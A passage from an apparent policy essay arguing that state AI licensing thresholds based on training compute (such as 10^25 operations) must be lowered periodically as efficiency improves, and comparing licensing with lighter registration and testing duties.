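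States would also have to change the number often. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, in about 15 months a run of 10^25 operations will achieve what 10^26 does now. To keep covering the same capability, states would have to lower the threshold to 10^24, where a run costs about $1.4 million and many harmless firms would need licenses. The sample clause could lower its registration threshold that far with much less burden, because those firms would only have to register and test, and the spending trigger would still cover firms like B and C. If states can agree on only one number, 10^25 is a reasonable starting point, provided they also agree on a fast way to change it.
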